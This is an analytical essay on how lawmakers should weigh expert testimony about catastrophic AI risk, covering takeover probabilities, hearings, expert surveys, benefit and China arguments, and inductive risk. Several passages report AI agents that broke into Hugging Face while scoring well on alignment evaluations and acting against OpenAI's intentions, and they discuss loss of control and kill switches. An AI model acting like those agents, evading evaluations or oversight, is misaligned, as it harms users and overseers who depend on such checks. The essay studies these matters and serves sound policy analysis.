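The witnesses who warn most strongly about AI put the risk at something like one in three, rather than one in a million. If they are right, this objection doesn't apply to them. It applies to a witness who can't defend a figure of 20 percent and falls back on saying that even the tiniest chance is too much, a standard that would also require governments to ban a good deal of ordinary biology research.

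### The Sanders panel of April 2026

On April 29, 2026, Sanders held a panel at the Capitol that lasted about 75 minutes and was livestreamed. He opened by describing AI as "a runaway train with no brakes". Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, took part, as did two Chinese researchers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who joined online. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent came up, though he wasn't on the panel. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panelists agreed such warnings were not overstated.

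Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "not overstated" is consistent with a true risk of either 15 or 90 percent. Tegmark's and Hinton's figures also measure different things. Tegmark's "a lot higher than 20%" was the chance that civilization collapses if AI development goes unregulated. That outcome is broader than extinction, and the condition is narrower than Hinton's, so Tegmark could give the higher number without disagreeing with Hinton.

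Tegmark gave an argument as well as a number. He told the audience to visit the Washington zoo and ask whether the smartest species was in the cages. The comparison vividly raises doubt that humans would stay in charge of something smarter, but a person could accept it completely and still not know whether to put the risk at 2 percent or 60 percent.

### The New York City Council hearing

In October the New York City Council asked both critics and companies how large the risk was. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that all 51 members met as a Committee of the Whole for the first time since 2022 to consider 10 AI bills. Jacob Coxon came voluntarily. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. Elon Musk's SpaceX did not attend but testified at a later council meeting, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX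 testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* from CBS News.

Coxon said that "on the current path" humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this "could end in human extinction". He therefore put the probability of losing control above 50 percent if companies carry on as they are. He didn't estimate the probability of extinction, so he didn't tell the council that humanity would probably die out.

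Turner also told the council that misaligned AI could become a greater threat than China. Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". The gap between Turner's and Coxon's estimates hardly matters for policy, because a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth less than twice as much at 60 percent as at 33 percent.

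The former employees did give the council some observations. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. Kokotajlo said that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", the tests meant to detect misalignment. If so, good scores on those tests are poor evidence of safety. These claims support the premise that the risk is not negligible, and company records could confirm or refute them. But Coxon and Turner didn't show how such facts lead to a probability of "more likely than not" or one in three.

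Coxon also doubted one of the council's own proposals, a kill switch for rogue AI systems. According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, he said that such tools "may be helpful in the short term" but were unlikely to be enough in the long run, and that some kind of slowdown in developing the most advanced models was needed. The value of a kill switch depends on how much of the risk it removes, so a council member could believe everything he said about the danger and still think the kill switch worth little.

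Council Speaker Julie Menin then asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the risk in the worst case. None gave a figure. Shane Cahill of Meta said he did not have the precise framework in front of him, and Menin called the inability to quantify the risk "troubling at best", according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*.

Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, didn't know the probability but said it made no difference whether it was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Dwyer said companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would keep control of them. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", and Dwyer repeated that the commitment to safety was what mattered, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

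It was unfair to call Dwyer flippant. Dwyer admitted ignorance and proposed a standard that puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as Bengio and Russell had wanted in 2023. Dwyer had not relied on a figure and then abandoned it, so the argument did not shift. Dwyer was also right that the difference between 1 and 20 percent doesn't matter for cheap measures.

The difference does matter for costly measures such as a long halt, and Dwyer's standard also requires an estimate of the risk. If even 1 percent is unacceptable, a company has to show that the risk from its next model is below that, and it can't do so by answering "I don't know." OpenAI might reply that Menin had asked about AI as a whole, and that the company could know its own models were safe without knowing the risk from everyone else's. After the breach in July, that claim would be hard to believe without evidence.

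Menin also asked about Sam Altman's remark to Politico, published the day before, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. Dwyer answered that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but OpenAI wanted to get the technology to as many people as possible, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. The two statements are consistent if Altman meant ordinary harms and Dwyer meant catastrophes. But to apply that distinction, a company has to estimate how likely its models are to cause each.

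### What a personal probability is evidence of

A personal probability measures how strongly someone believes something. Suppose Turner is offered two bets with the same prize. He wins the first if AI takes over, and the second if he draws the one red ball from a bag of three. If he thinks the chance of a takeover is one in three, he shouldn't care which bet he gets. Because the number describes his state of mind, he can report it honestly without having counted anything.

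An estimate of one in three from a person who has worked on advanced AI is still evidence that someone who knows the technology has not found a convincing reason to dismiss the danger. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is evidence that he means what he says. His estimate may also reflect things he saw there, in which case a committee would learn more by asking what they were.

A personal probability is a judgment rather than a measured frequency, and a single outcome can't show whether it was accurate. If AI kills everyone, no one will be able to check the forecasts. Accuracy on shorter-term forecasts offers some indirect evidence, but someone who correctly predicts how fast AI learns to write code may still be wrong about whether it will take over.

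Testimony from more experts adds less evidence than it seems to, because experts have often read the same papers and persuaded one another. If ten of them put the risk at 20 percent, that may amount to two or three independent opinions. Witnesses may also not represent the field, because organizers choose whom to invite and people who think the danger is negligible seldom resign in protest over it.

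Estimates from different people are also hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10–20 percent for Hinton to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. According to the paper, many experts give no time frame, they mean different things by "doom", and their numbers depend heavily on what they assume about future AI and how society responds. Paul Christiano's 46 percent, for example, was the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20 percent.

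Courts can avoid the difficulty by excluding the subject, as the judge in *Musk v. OpenAI* did with testimony about extinction. A legislature considering a law about catastrophic risk can't exclude it, but it can ask each witness the same questions: which outcome their probability estimate covers, by what date, what it assumes about who does what, and what evidence would lead them to halve or double it.

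### Surveys of experts

Asking many people the same question in a survey reduces the problem of hand-picked witnesses. The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues included a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high answers.

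A witness can therefore describe the same survey in several ways without saying anything false. A skeptic can say that the typical researcher put the risk at 5 percent, while an alarmed witness can say that researchers put it at 16 percent on average, or that 38 to 51 percent of them gave an outcome that bad at least a 10 percent chance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the 38 percent as part of its case that the field broadly agrees the threat is significant. But 62 percent of respondents to that question put the probability below 10 percent. Many of them may still think the threat is significant, and even a 5 percent chance of such an outcome would be a good reason to think so.

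The answers are also three years old. AI has advanced greatly since then, so some of the researchers have probably changed their estimates, but the survey can't show whether they raised or lowered them.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience at a Harvard talk answered a similar question. Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' average. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the wording of the question differed slightly, and more than two years had passed since the researchers answered. The paper can't separate these causes, but the result is a reason for caution about estimates from any group of people who came because they were worried, including those at a hearing.

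*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study of experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts rated the severity of risks in their own areas of expertise, in three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of 24 types of risk, they gave at least a 10 percent probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest probabilities were 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks.

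These numbers are similar to Hinton's, but they concern much smaller harms. A catastrophe in the study meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. If each life is valued at $13 million, a million deaths amount to $13 trillion, which is 130 times the financial threshold. Two experts could therefore both have answered "20 percent" when one had in mind a very expensive cyberattack and the other a pandemic.

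Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match. They describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and caution that 18 risks of 10 percent don't add up to near-certain catastrophe, because the same event could belong to several categories. They note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition of catastrophe, about 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The difference in definition must explain much of that gap, but nobody knows how much.

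Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecast from one such tournament, in which the median specialist gave a roughly 3 percent chance that AI causes human extinction this century. The tournament's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, gave about 0.4 percent. Both groups answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, and AI has since progressed faster than either expected, so their low estimates deserve less weight. But a committee that heard only from Coxon and Turner would not have known that careful forecasters had ever given such numbers.

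The Delphi study also covered how much difference precautions would make, which witnesses rarely address. If governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps, the experts thought the chance of catastrophe would fall by about 10 percentage points, to 12 percent, for dangerous capabilities and by 8 points, to 9 percent, for misalignment. A 10-point reduction would be worth $1.3 trillion if each catastrophe meant a million deaths, or $10 billion if it meant $100 billion in losses. The researchers deliberately left the steps undefined, so different experts may have imagined different policies, and a senator can't credit the 10 points to any particular bill.

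## Arguments from benefits and from competition with China

Witnesses who oppose restrictions on AI mainly use two arguments. The benefit argument has three premises:

1. AI will bring great benefits.
2. The proposed restriction would prevent or delay them.
3. The lost benefits would probably be worth more than the harm avoided.

They conclude that lawmakers should restrict AI only if someone makes a very strong case for doing so. The competition argument concerns rivals, usually China:

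1. China is trying to build the same kind of AI.
2. It will carry on even if the United States stops.
3. A restriction would therefore cost the United States its lead without making anyone safer.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the dangers of staying in the race.

Witnesses often combine the arguments from benefits and from competition with China, but the two require different evidence. The argument from benefits doesn't depend on the United States having rivals. A country may also want a dangerous technology mainly to avoid being the only one without it, so the argument from competition could be right even if AI did more harm than good.

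### Russell's $14 quadrillion

In July 2023 Stuart Russell told senators that general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do everything people can, would have a cash value of at least $14 quadrillion. Russell also wanted more regulation.

He had published the calculation a year earlier in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), which supposed that AI raised everyone on Earth to the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile, a level he admitted choosing somewhat arbitrarily. World output would rise from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion, a gain of $674 trillion. To value an income that continues forever, economists divide the yearly amount by a discount rate, which measures how much less people value money for each year they have to wait. At 5 percent, the gain is worth $13.5 quadrillion today. Russell evidently rounded this up to $14 quadrillion for the Senate, which corresponds to a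 slightly higher gain of $700 trillion a year.

The total depends heavily on the discount rate. At 2 percent it would be about $34 quadrillion. The cost of delay hardly depends on the rate, because a one-year delay loses roughly one year of extra output. It depends more on how fast the technology spreads. Russell calculated that the total would fall to $9.4 quadrillion if the spread took ten years, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it took twenty. In the twenty-year case, a one-year delay would cost about $320 trillion, half as much as if the benefits came all at once. With all eight billion lives valued at $13 million each, that delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points.

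Russell estimated the value of a goal, and didn't predict that the world would reach it. He set aside politics and economics, and warned that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology. But he assumed only wider use of existing inventions, so the true value could be higher.

Russell used the figure to explain why companies would keep building AI. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, compared the prize to "a gigantic magnet" whose pull grows stronger as developers get closer, and called current investment a rounding error beside it. In his spoken statement, he followed the magnet comparison immediately with Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect machines to take control. So he was arguing that the prize makes AI very hard to stop, that nobody yet knows how to control it, and that governments should therefore regulate it before developers succeed.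 Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to other researchers, raised the figure to $15 quadrillion and again used it to explain why AI was becoming harder to stop.

Russell's written summary attributed the benefits to *safe* general-purpose AI. A person can accept his estimate and reject his warning, but anyone who uses the number against regulation has to keep that condition. If people lose control of AI, they lose the $14 quadrillion too, so even someone who counted only the money would have a reason to wait if waiting made AI safer. At a 5 percent discount rate, a one-year delay increases the expected present value of the benefits if it raises the chance of a safe outcome from 80 percent to more than 84 percent.

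### How much risk the benefits could justify

Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, asked what maximum one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in return for AI that made the economy grow by 10 percent a year. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, the answer is 33 percent. If the value of extra income falls faster than that, the answer is 2 percent or less, because additional purchases, such as a fourth television, are then worth very little compared with more years of life.

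Turner's estimate of "roughly one in three" is about the highest that the first assumption allows and far too high under the second. The choice between them depends on how much people value extra wealth. That is not a question about AI, and a computer scientist has no special knowledge of it.

Jones's low figure may be too strict. He points out that such rapid growth could also bring a cure for cancer, and that extra years of life don't lose their value to people as quickly as extra consumer goods do. Much of the gain in Russell's calculation would also go to people who are now poor, for whom extra income is worth a great deal.

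The second premise of the benefit argument, that restriction would delay the benefits, depends on which AI a law restricts. RAND, a research organization, simulated one economy in which AI only assists people and another in which autonomous AI can replace them completely. Autonomous AI added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual economic growth, enough to roughly double output within 20 years. RAND presents its results as an upper bound because it assumed that the autonomous systems would be safe and aligned, which nobody has shown. A law against fully autonomous AI could therefore be very expensive, but it would preserve the benefits of assistive AI.

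### What changed in Altman's testimony

In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested that the government license and test the most capable models. He returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that he now urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, as did executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud-computing company CoreWeave.

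Altman said that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be "disastrous," according to *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether they needed standards from NIST, the federal standards agency. Three said yes, but Altman answered, "I don't think we need it," and added that it could be helpful, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

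His reason was competition. Tech Brew (2025) reported him saying that if OpenAI couldn't build what people wanted, they would turn to a better product from someone "not stymied in the same way". If that competitor were another American company, a rule that applied to all American companies would solve the problem. His argument therefore counts against having a rule only if the competitor is outside its reach.

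In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) predicted that the good from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he loosely defined as AI that works at a human level in many fields, would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". He also said that American-led AI must prevail over authoritarian AI. He acknowledged that AGI had to be safe and would create new risks, but he gave the subject only a few sentences and proposed no law to deal with it.

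Altman had been just as confident in 2023, when he said the benefits of OpenAI's tools "vastly outweigh the risks". But those were products people already used, so a senator could have asked for evidence. In 2025 he made the claim about a technology that didn't exist yet. He also reversed his recommendation on licensing, and the main danger he described changed from the technology going "quite wrong" to America falling behind.

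He changed his position between hearings, not under questioning. He may have faced little challenge, since Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential.

Some of the evidence had changed as well. Tech Brew mentioned an administration opposed to regulation and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had made the competition look closer. DeepSeek was a good reason to take Chinese competition more seriously, but it didn't show that AI had become safer. Altman also told the committee he was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term. In 2016 his co-founder Greg Brockman had told a Senate hearing that it was probably 10 to 100 years away. If Altman was right, testing models before release had become more urgent. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood,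 which is plausible but hard to prove.

He has since partly returned to his earlier position. In September 2026 he publicly endorsed a call by Dario Amodei of Anthropic for the industry to slow down, according to Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things*. When he spoke to Politico the next month about accepting "some bad things", he said he wouldn't give up broad access to AI even to eliminate scams and major hacks. But he excluded catastrophic risks and loss of control from this trade-off, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*. That exception greatly narrows the benefit argument. Altman can still use it against a rule meant to stop every scam, but he could oppose a rule meant to prevent loss of control only by showing that it wouldn't work or would do too much other damage.

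### A hearing about stroke care and factories

At a March 3, 2026 hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help", a Senate Commerce subcommittee presented AI mainly as an economic tool. Three of the four witnesses came from companies, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026). Senator Ted Budd, the chair, opened by warning that China was well placed to spread AI quickly through its economy.

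The witnesses mostly discussed products that already exist. Brittany Ng of Siemens said industrial AI had cut machine downtime by 50 percent and reached 99.99 percent accuracy in quality control. These claims describe observed results, so a senator could check them by asking which factories the figures came from and how Siemens measured the improvement. Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists, said AI was already catching tears in the aorta and helping coordinate stroke care.

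Giannikopoulos also estimated that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 800,000 Americans a year. The benefit of AI would be only the share of this harm that it prevents, minus the harm from any new errors it causes. The safety organization ECRI had ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health care hazards for 2026.

Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, the only witness from outside industry, was less optimistic, but his complaint was that the United States had missed its 2019 goal of doubling funding for AI research.

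The hearing gave senators decent evidence of AI's benefits but very little evidence that safety rules would prevent them. A limit on training the most advanced models wouldn't stop a factory from using AI for quality control. Ng herself asked lawmakers to treat industrial AI differently from consumer AI, and if they can write such a law, they can restrict one kind without delaying the other.

### Which benefits have arrived

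Altman's 2025 statement included forecasts with dates, so it is possible to compare them with events.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI would help people make new discoveries (Altman, 2023) | Observed in mathematics |
| Tools for sophisticated software engineering in 2025 (Altman) | Observed |
| AI "may" bring breakthroughs in climate, health and national security in 2026 by designing experiments (Altman) | Mostly still a forecast |
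| Robots "could" take over routine physical tasks in 2027 (Altman) | Not yet due |
| A tenfold rise in world output (Russell, no date) | Still hypothetical |

AI has had its clearest success in mathematics, where its new proofs were complete as soon as someone had checked them. Progress in medicine is slower because even a very promising drug has to go through trials in patients before it helps anyone. A witness who cites the proofs as evidence that AI will soon cure cancer is still making a forecast, though a more credible one than in 2023.

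The proofs also strengthen the benefit argument's second premise. They came from very advanced models, so a halt to frontier development in 2023 would probably have delayed them, which isn't true of the products at the March hearing. But the proofs make warnings more credible too, because an AI system that can outdo mathematicians may be able to outwit the people supervising it.

In computer security, AI's ability to find flaws had been observed by June 2026, but safer software was still largely a forecast. At a House hearing that month, Jack Cable of the software security company Corridor said that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 software flaws found by its Mythos model, of which only 6 percent had been fixed. Sandra Joyce of Google told the same hearing that her team had found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The transcript is in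 *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). Whether the public gains overall depends on whether defenders repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

### Ernst, Peters and Gallego on China

Senators debated the competition argument at the hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30, 2026. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, who wanted the United States to keep developing AI while strengthening safeguards. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage if China didn't accept similar limits.

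Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted what he called "this whole China hypothesis". Liu reported that he asked whether a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in an economy it controls tightly. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that China would leave AI unregulated, but it is weaker against Ernst, who said only that China wouldn't pause. A government can censor chatbots strictly and still want its companies to build the most capable models.

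The two countries may also want different things. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026), given to the House committee on competition with China, says that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use, not to achieve AGI. If so, the first premise is wrong about the Chinese government, although Chinese companies may be more ambitious.

Some lawmakers worry about which country's models developers will build on, which is a different contest from the race toward AGI. Representative Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the June hearing, feared that developers everywhere would choose Chinese models because anyone can download them free and run them cheaply. The United States could lose that contest even if its companies had the most capable models, so moving faster toward AGI wouldn't necessarily help. Ogles wanted good American models that people could also download and adapt.

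He and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, also described how foreign developers train models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. To the extent that Chinese companies rely on distillation, an American slowdown would slow them too. They would probably still catch up somewhat, but the third premise, that the United States would give up its lead for nothing, would be too pessimistic.

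Witnesses and lawmakers have also used competition to argue *for* safeguards. In July 2023 Amodei told senators that controlling the supply of chips would give America "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing the lead, according to the Senate record. New Kerala's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reports that members of both parties warned at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026 that America could lose its technological edge unless it strengthened AI safeguards. Stolen models and insecure software help rivals, so security rules can protect a lead even if they slow companies slightly.

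Some opponents of domestic restrictions think China might accept some limits on AI. In September 2026 Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, rejected any "throttle" on American innovators but said that a summit between the American and Chinese presidents could produce narrow guardrails, including human oversight in military command, according to Yeni Şafak's *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry*. Such an agreement would fall far short of a pause, but it would show that the two governments can negotiate about AI.

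Russell gave a different reply in his 2024 talk, saying that companies warn of China taking over the world because they have chosen a kind of AI whose safety nobody can vouch for. He compared them to an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers, then complained when regulators noticed that the birds ate people. The comparison is a fair account of who should bear the burden of proof, but it doesn't answer Ernst, because China could keep developing the same kind of AI.

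### Turner's answer

Alex Turner challenged the fourth premise, that losing the lead would be worse than the dangers of racing. At the New York City Council hearing in October, Speaker Julie Menin asked how to balance developing advanced models against the technology race with China. According to Ya Libnan, Turner replied that China was "not our only potential adversary". He said there was a reasonably high chance that "we are racing to build and grow our own adversary here at home", in the form of misaligned AI that might one day be more powerful than China.

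If he is right, the country that wins the race could be the first to lose control of its own AI. The competition argument assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI can use it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not doing what OpenAI wanted.

The strength of Turner's answer depends on how likely a takeover is. If the chance is one in three, as he thinks, it is hard to imagine how a Chinese lead could be worse than continuing to race. If it is one in a thousand, a senator could reasonably worry more about China. In his answer to Menin, Turner gave no evidence for his forecast of a "reasonably high chance."

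Even at one in three, he hasn't shown that the United States should stop alone. If Chinese companies carried on and built a misaligned AI, Americans would face the same adversary a little later. Turner called misaligned AI "everyone's adversary", which is a better argument for an agreement with China than for a unilateral halt. Russell made a similar case in his written testimony in 2023. He thought agreement should be possible because every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control, and he cited the international rules on nuclear safety and ozone-depleting chemicals. A shared interest may not be enough, because each country would do best if it secretly continued while the other slowed down. A witness who recommends an agreement therefore also has to tell lawmakers how each side could check that the other was complying.

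## What neutrality can mean for a witness

When Alex Turner told the New York City Council that misaligned AI could become a greater threat than China, he took a side in a political dispute. Critics of such testimony often say an expert should be neutral. Some mean the witness should have no stake in the outcome. Others mean the witness should take no side on policy, or keep values out of judgments of fact.

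A witness can meet any one of these standards and fail the rest. A retired physicist with no money in AI may campaign for a ban on it. An AI company employee who owns shares in the company may report a test result without recommending anything. A researcher with no shares and no policy to promote may report a doubtful result because ignoring it could be dangerous, which is a value judgment.

A committee could in principle check financial records to see whether a witness has a stake. But few people who know the most advanced AI models well would pass such a check, since most of them have worked for a company that builds the models or depend on one for access. Courts don't expect financial independence. Each side pays its own experts, although English courts tell those experts that their duty to the court comes first. The transcript usually shows whether a witness took a side on policy. The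 influence of a witness's values on their judgments of fact is much harder to detect, and several philosophers think witnesses can't avoid it.

### Pielke's four roles

*The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., describes four roles that experts can play in politics and compares them to ways of helping a visitor find somewhere to eat. An issue advocate steers the visitor to one restaurant. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as how far away the nearest Thai restaurant is. An honest broker describes the whole range of restaurants and leaves the choice to the visitor. A pure scientist offers general facts about nutrition and takes no interest in where the visitor goes.

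| Role | What the expert does | AI testimony that comes close |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes findings without regard to any decision | None, since anyone who accepts a committee's invitation has left this role |
| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions from decision-makers | Hobbhahn, asked when AI reasoning would become hard to read |
| Issue advocate | Argues for a particular option | Kokotajlo, on cutting the computing power used for AI research |
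| Honest broker | Sets out many options and their likely effects | Ohm, on which existing laws might cover damage by AI agents |

Witnesses change roles within a single hearing. Ohm went on to urge strict liability, which made him an advocate. Painter first gave senators figures about the Hugging Face breach, as a science arbiter would, and then asked companies and the government to disclose more.

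Pielke regards advocacy as a normal part of democracy, but he objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, in which experts claim to be discussing only the science while promoting a political position. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) is a borderline case. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that his comments would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". In the same statement, he said policymakers should improve existing channels for sharing security information instead of creating entirely new ones. He also wanted the government to make clear when information that companies volunteer might become public.

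Those are recommendations, and both would suit the Forum's six members, which already use the existing channels. Meserole named the companies and argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster, so he was hardly hiding anything. But a representative who took the disclaimer literally could have missed that he was arguing against one option.

Pielke thinks science arbiters are most useful when people share a goal and the facts are fairly certain. If a tornado is approaching a town, everyone wants to know where it is heading and will act on the answer. His opposite example is abortion, where more facts won't settle the dispute. AI risk resembles both cases. Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, but people disagree about the facts and about how much they would give up to reduce a small risk.

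Pielke expects committees or institutions to do most of the work of an honest broker, because one person rarely knows all the options. Congress once had such an institution in the Office of Technology Assessment, which described policy options without choosing among them. Even an honest broker has to decide which options to list, and can narrow the choice by, for example, including three kinds of licensing but omitting both a halt to training and the option of no regulation.

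### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't do their job without making value judgments. His paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, has an argument with four premises:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
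4. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People should demand much stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

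Suppose an AI evaluator has to call a model safe or unsafe. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the harm from wrongly calling it safe, and *D* the harm from wrongly calling it unsafe. The evaluator should call it safe only if *p* × *L* is less than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which means that *p* must be below *D* / (*L* + *D*). If *L* is nine times *D*, the cutoff is 10 percent. If *L* is 99 times *D*, the cutoff is 1 percent. Two evaluators who both put the probability at 5 percent could therefore give a committee opposite answers, and they could not determine which cutoff was right by studying the test data further.

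Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. The same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, he pointed out, so no single standard of evidence could suit every use. On this view, the two evaluators should both say "5 percent" and let the senators choose the cutoff.

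Jeffrey's reply is attractive for legislatures because voters elect senators, not computer scientists, to decide which risks to take. But Rudner had already argued that a scientist who settles on a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is the right one. Jeffrey could answer that people can have a degree of belief without deciding to have it. That answer works for private beliefs, but a witness who gives a number to the Senate has decided that the analysis behind it is good enough to present.

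Heather Douglas gave a stronger answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at choices scientists make before they calculate a probability. Her main example was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumors, because some slides were borderline. Pathologists who count borderline cases as tumors will overstate the danger more often, while those who leave them out will understate it more often. Any probability later calculated from the counts depends on that choice.

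AI evaluators face borderline cases too. When METR listed incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, it had to decide what counted as deliberate. Forecasters make similar choices, as Kokotajlo did when he shortened the task length he thought AI would need to master.

The philosopher Katie Steele pointed out in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) that experts often have to fit their beliefs to a coarse scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent. A scientist who can only put the probability somewhere between 60 and 75 percent has to decide whether it would be worse to say "likely" when the term doesn't apply or to avoid it when it does. A witness who tells senators that a risk is "substantial" makes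 a similar choice, but without a published scale that defines the word.

Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to count as evidence. By her standard, Jacob Coxon could warn the New York City Council on weaker evidence than he would want for a routine claim, because missing a catastrophe would be worse than raising a false alarm. But he could not treat how terrible extinction would be as a reason to think it likely.

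Probabilities help even if Douglas is right. If a witness says "5 percent" and explains how she classified the doubtful cases, a senator can apply a different cutoff or ask how the figure would change without those cases. If she says only "unsafe", the senator has to accept her cutoff without knowing what it was.

### Hansen's testimony in 1988

James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee on June 23, 1988, that global warming had begun. He reported that the Earth was about 0.4°C warmer than its 1950 to 1980 average, and that chance would produce a rise that large only about 1 percent of the time. He was therefore 99 percent confident that the warming trend was real. He claimed separately, with "a high degree of confidence", that the greenhouse effect was causing it.

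The next day *The New York Times* combined the two, reporting him as 99 percent certain that carbon dioxide and other artificial gases had caused the warming. His calculation tested only whether chance could explain the warming, and even that depended on how well scientists understood natural variation. To identify the greenhouse effect as the cause, Hansen needed other evidence, such as climate models.

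Many climate scientists thought Hansen was probably right but had spoken too soon. In 1990 the IPCC wrote that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more. It had much the same temperature records as Hansen, but disagreed with him partly about natural variation, a question of fact, and partly about how sure a scientist should be before making such an announcement. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), Hansen complained that scientists worry more about crying wolf than about warning people too late. That is a disagreement about inductive risk, and it helps explain how honest experts could read similar data and give lawmakers different answers.

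In 1988 Hansen described the science and didn't propose limits on emissions, so he was closer to Pielke's science arbiter than to an issue advocate. He became an advocate later, when he campaigned for a carbon fee, was arrested at protests, and left NASA in 2013 to spend more time on activism. His later advocacy doesn't show whether his evidence was strong enough in 1988. Being right about the cause doesn't show it either, because a scientist can reach a true conclusion before the evidence justifies it.

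Hansen also had an employer with an interest in what he said. In 1989 the White House budget office changed his written testimony to make his conclusions sound less certain, and he told the senators about the change. AI companies can put similar pressure on employees who testify for them, although a company that can choose which employee to send doesn't need to edit the testimony.

### Reports that make no recommendations

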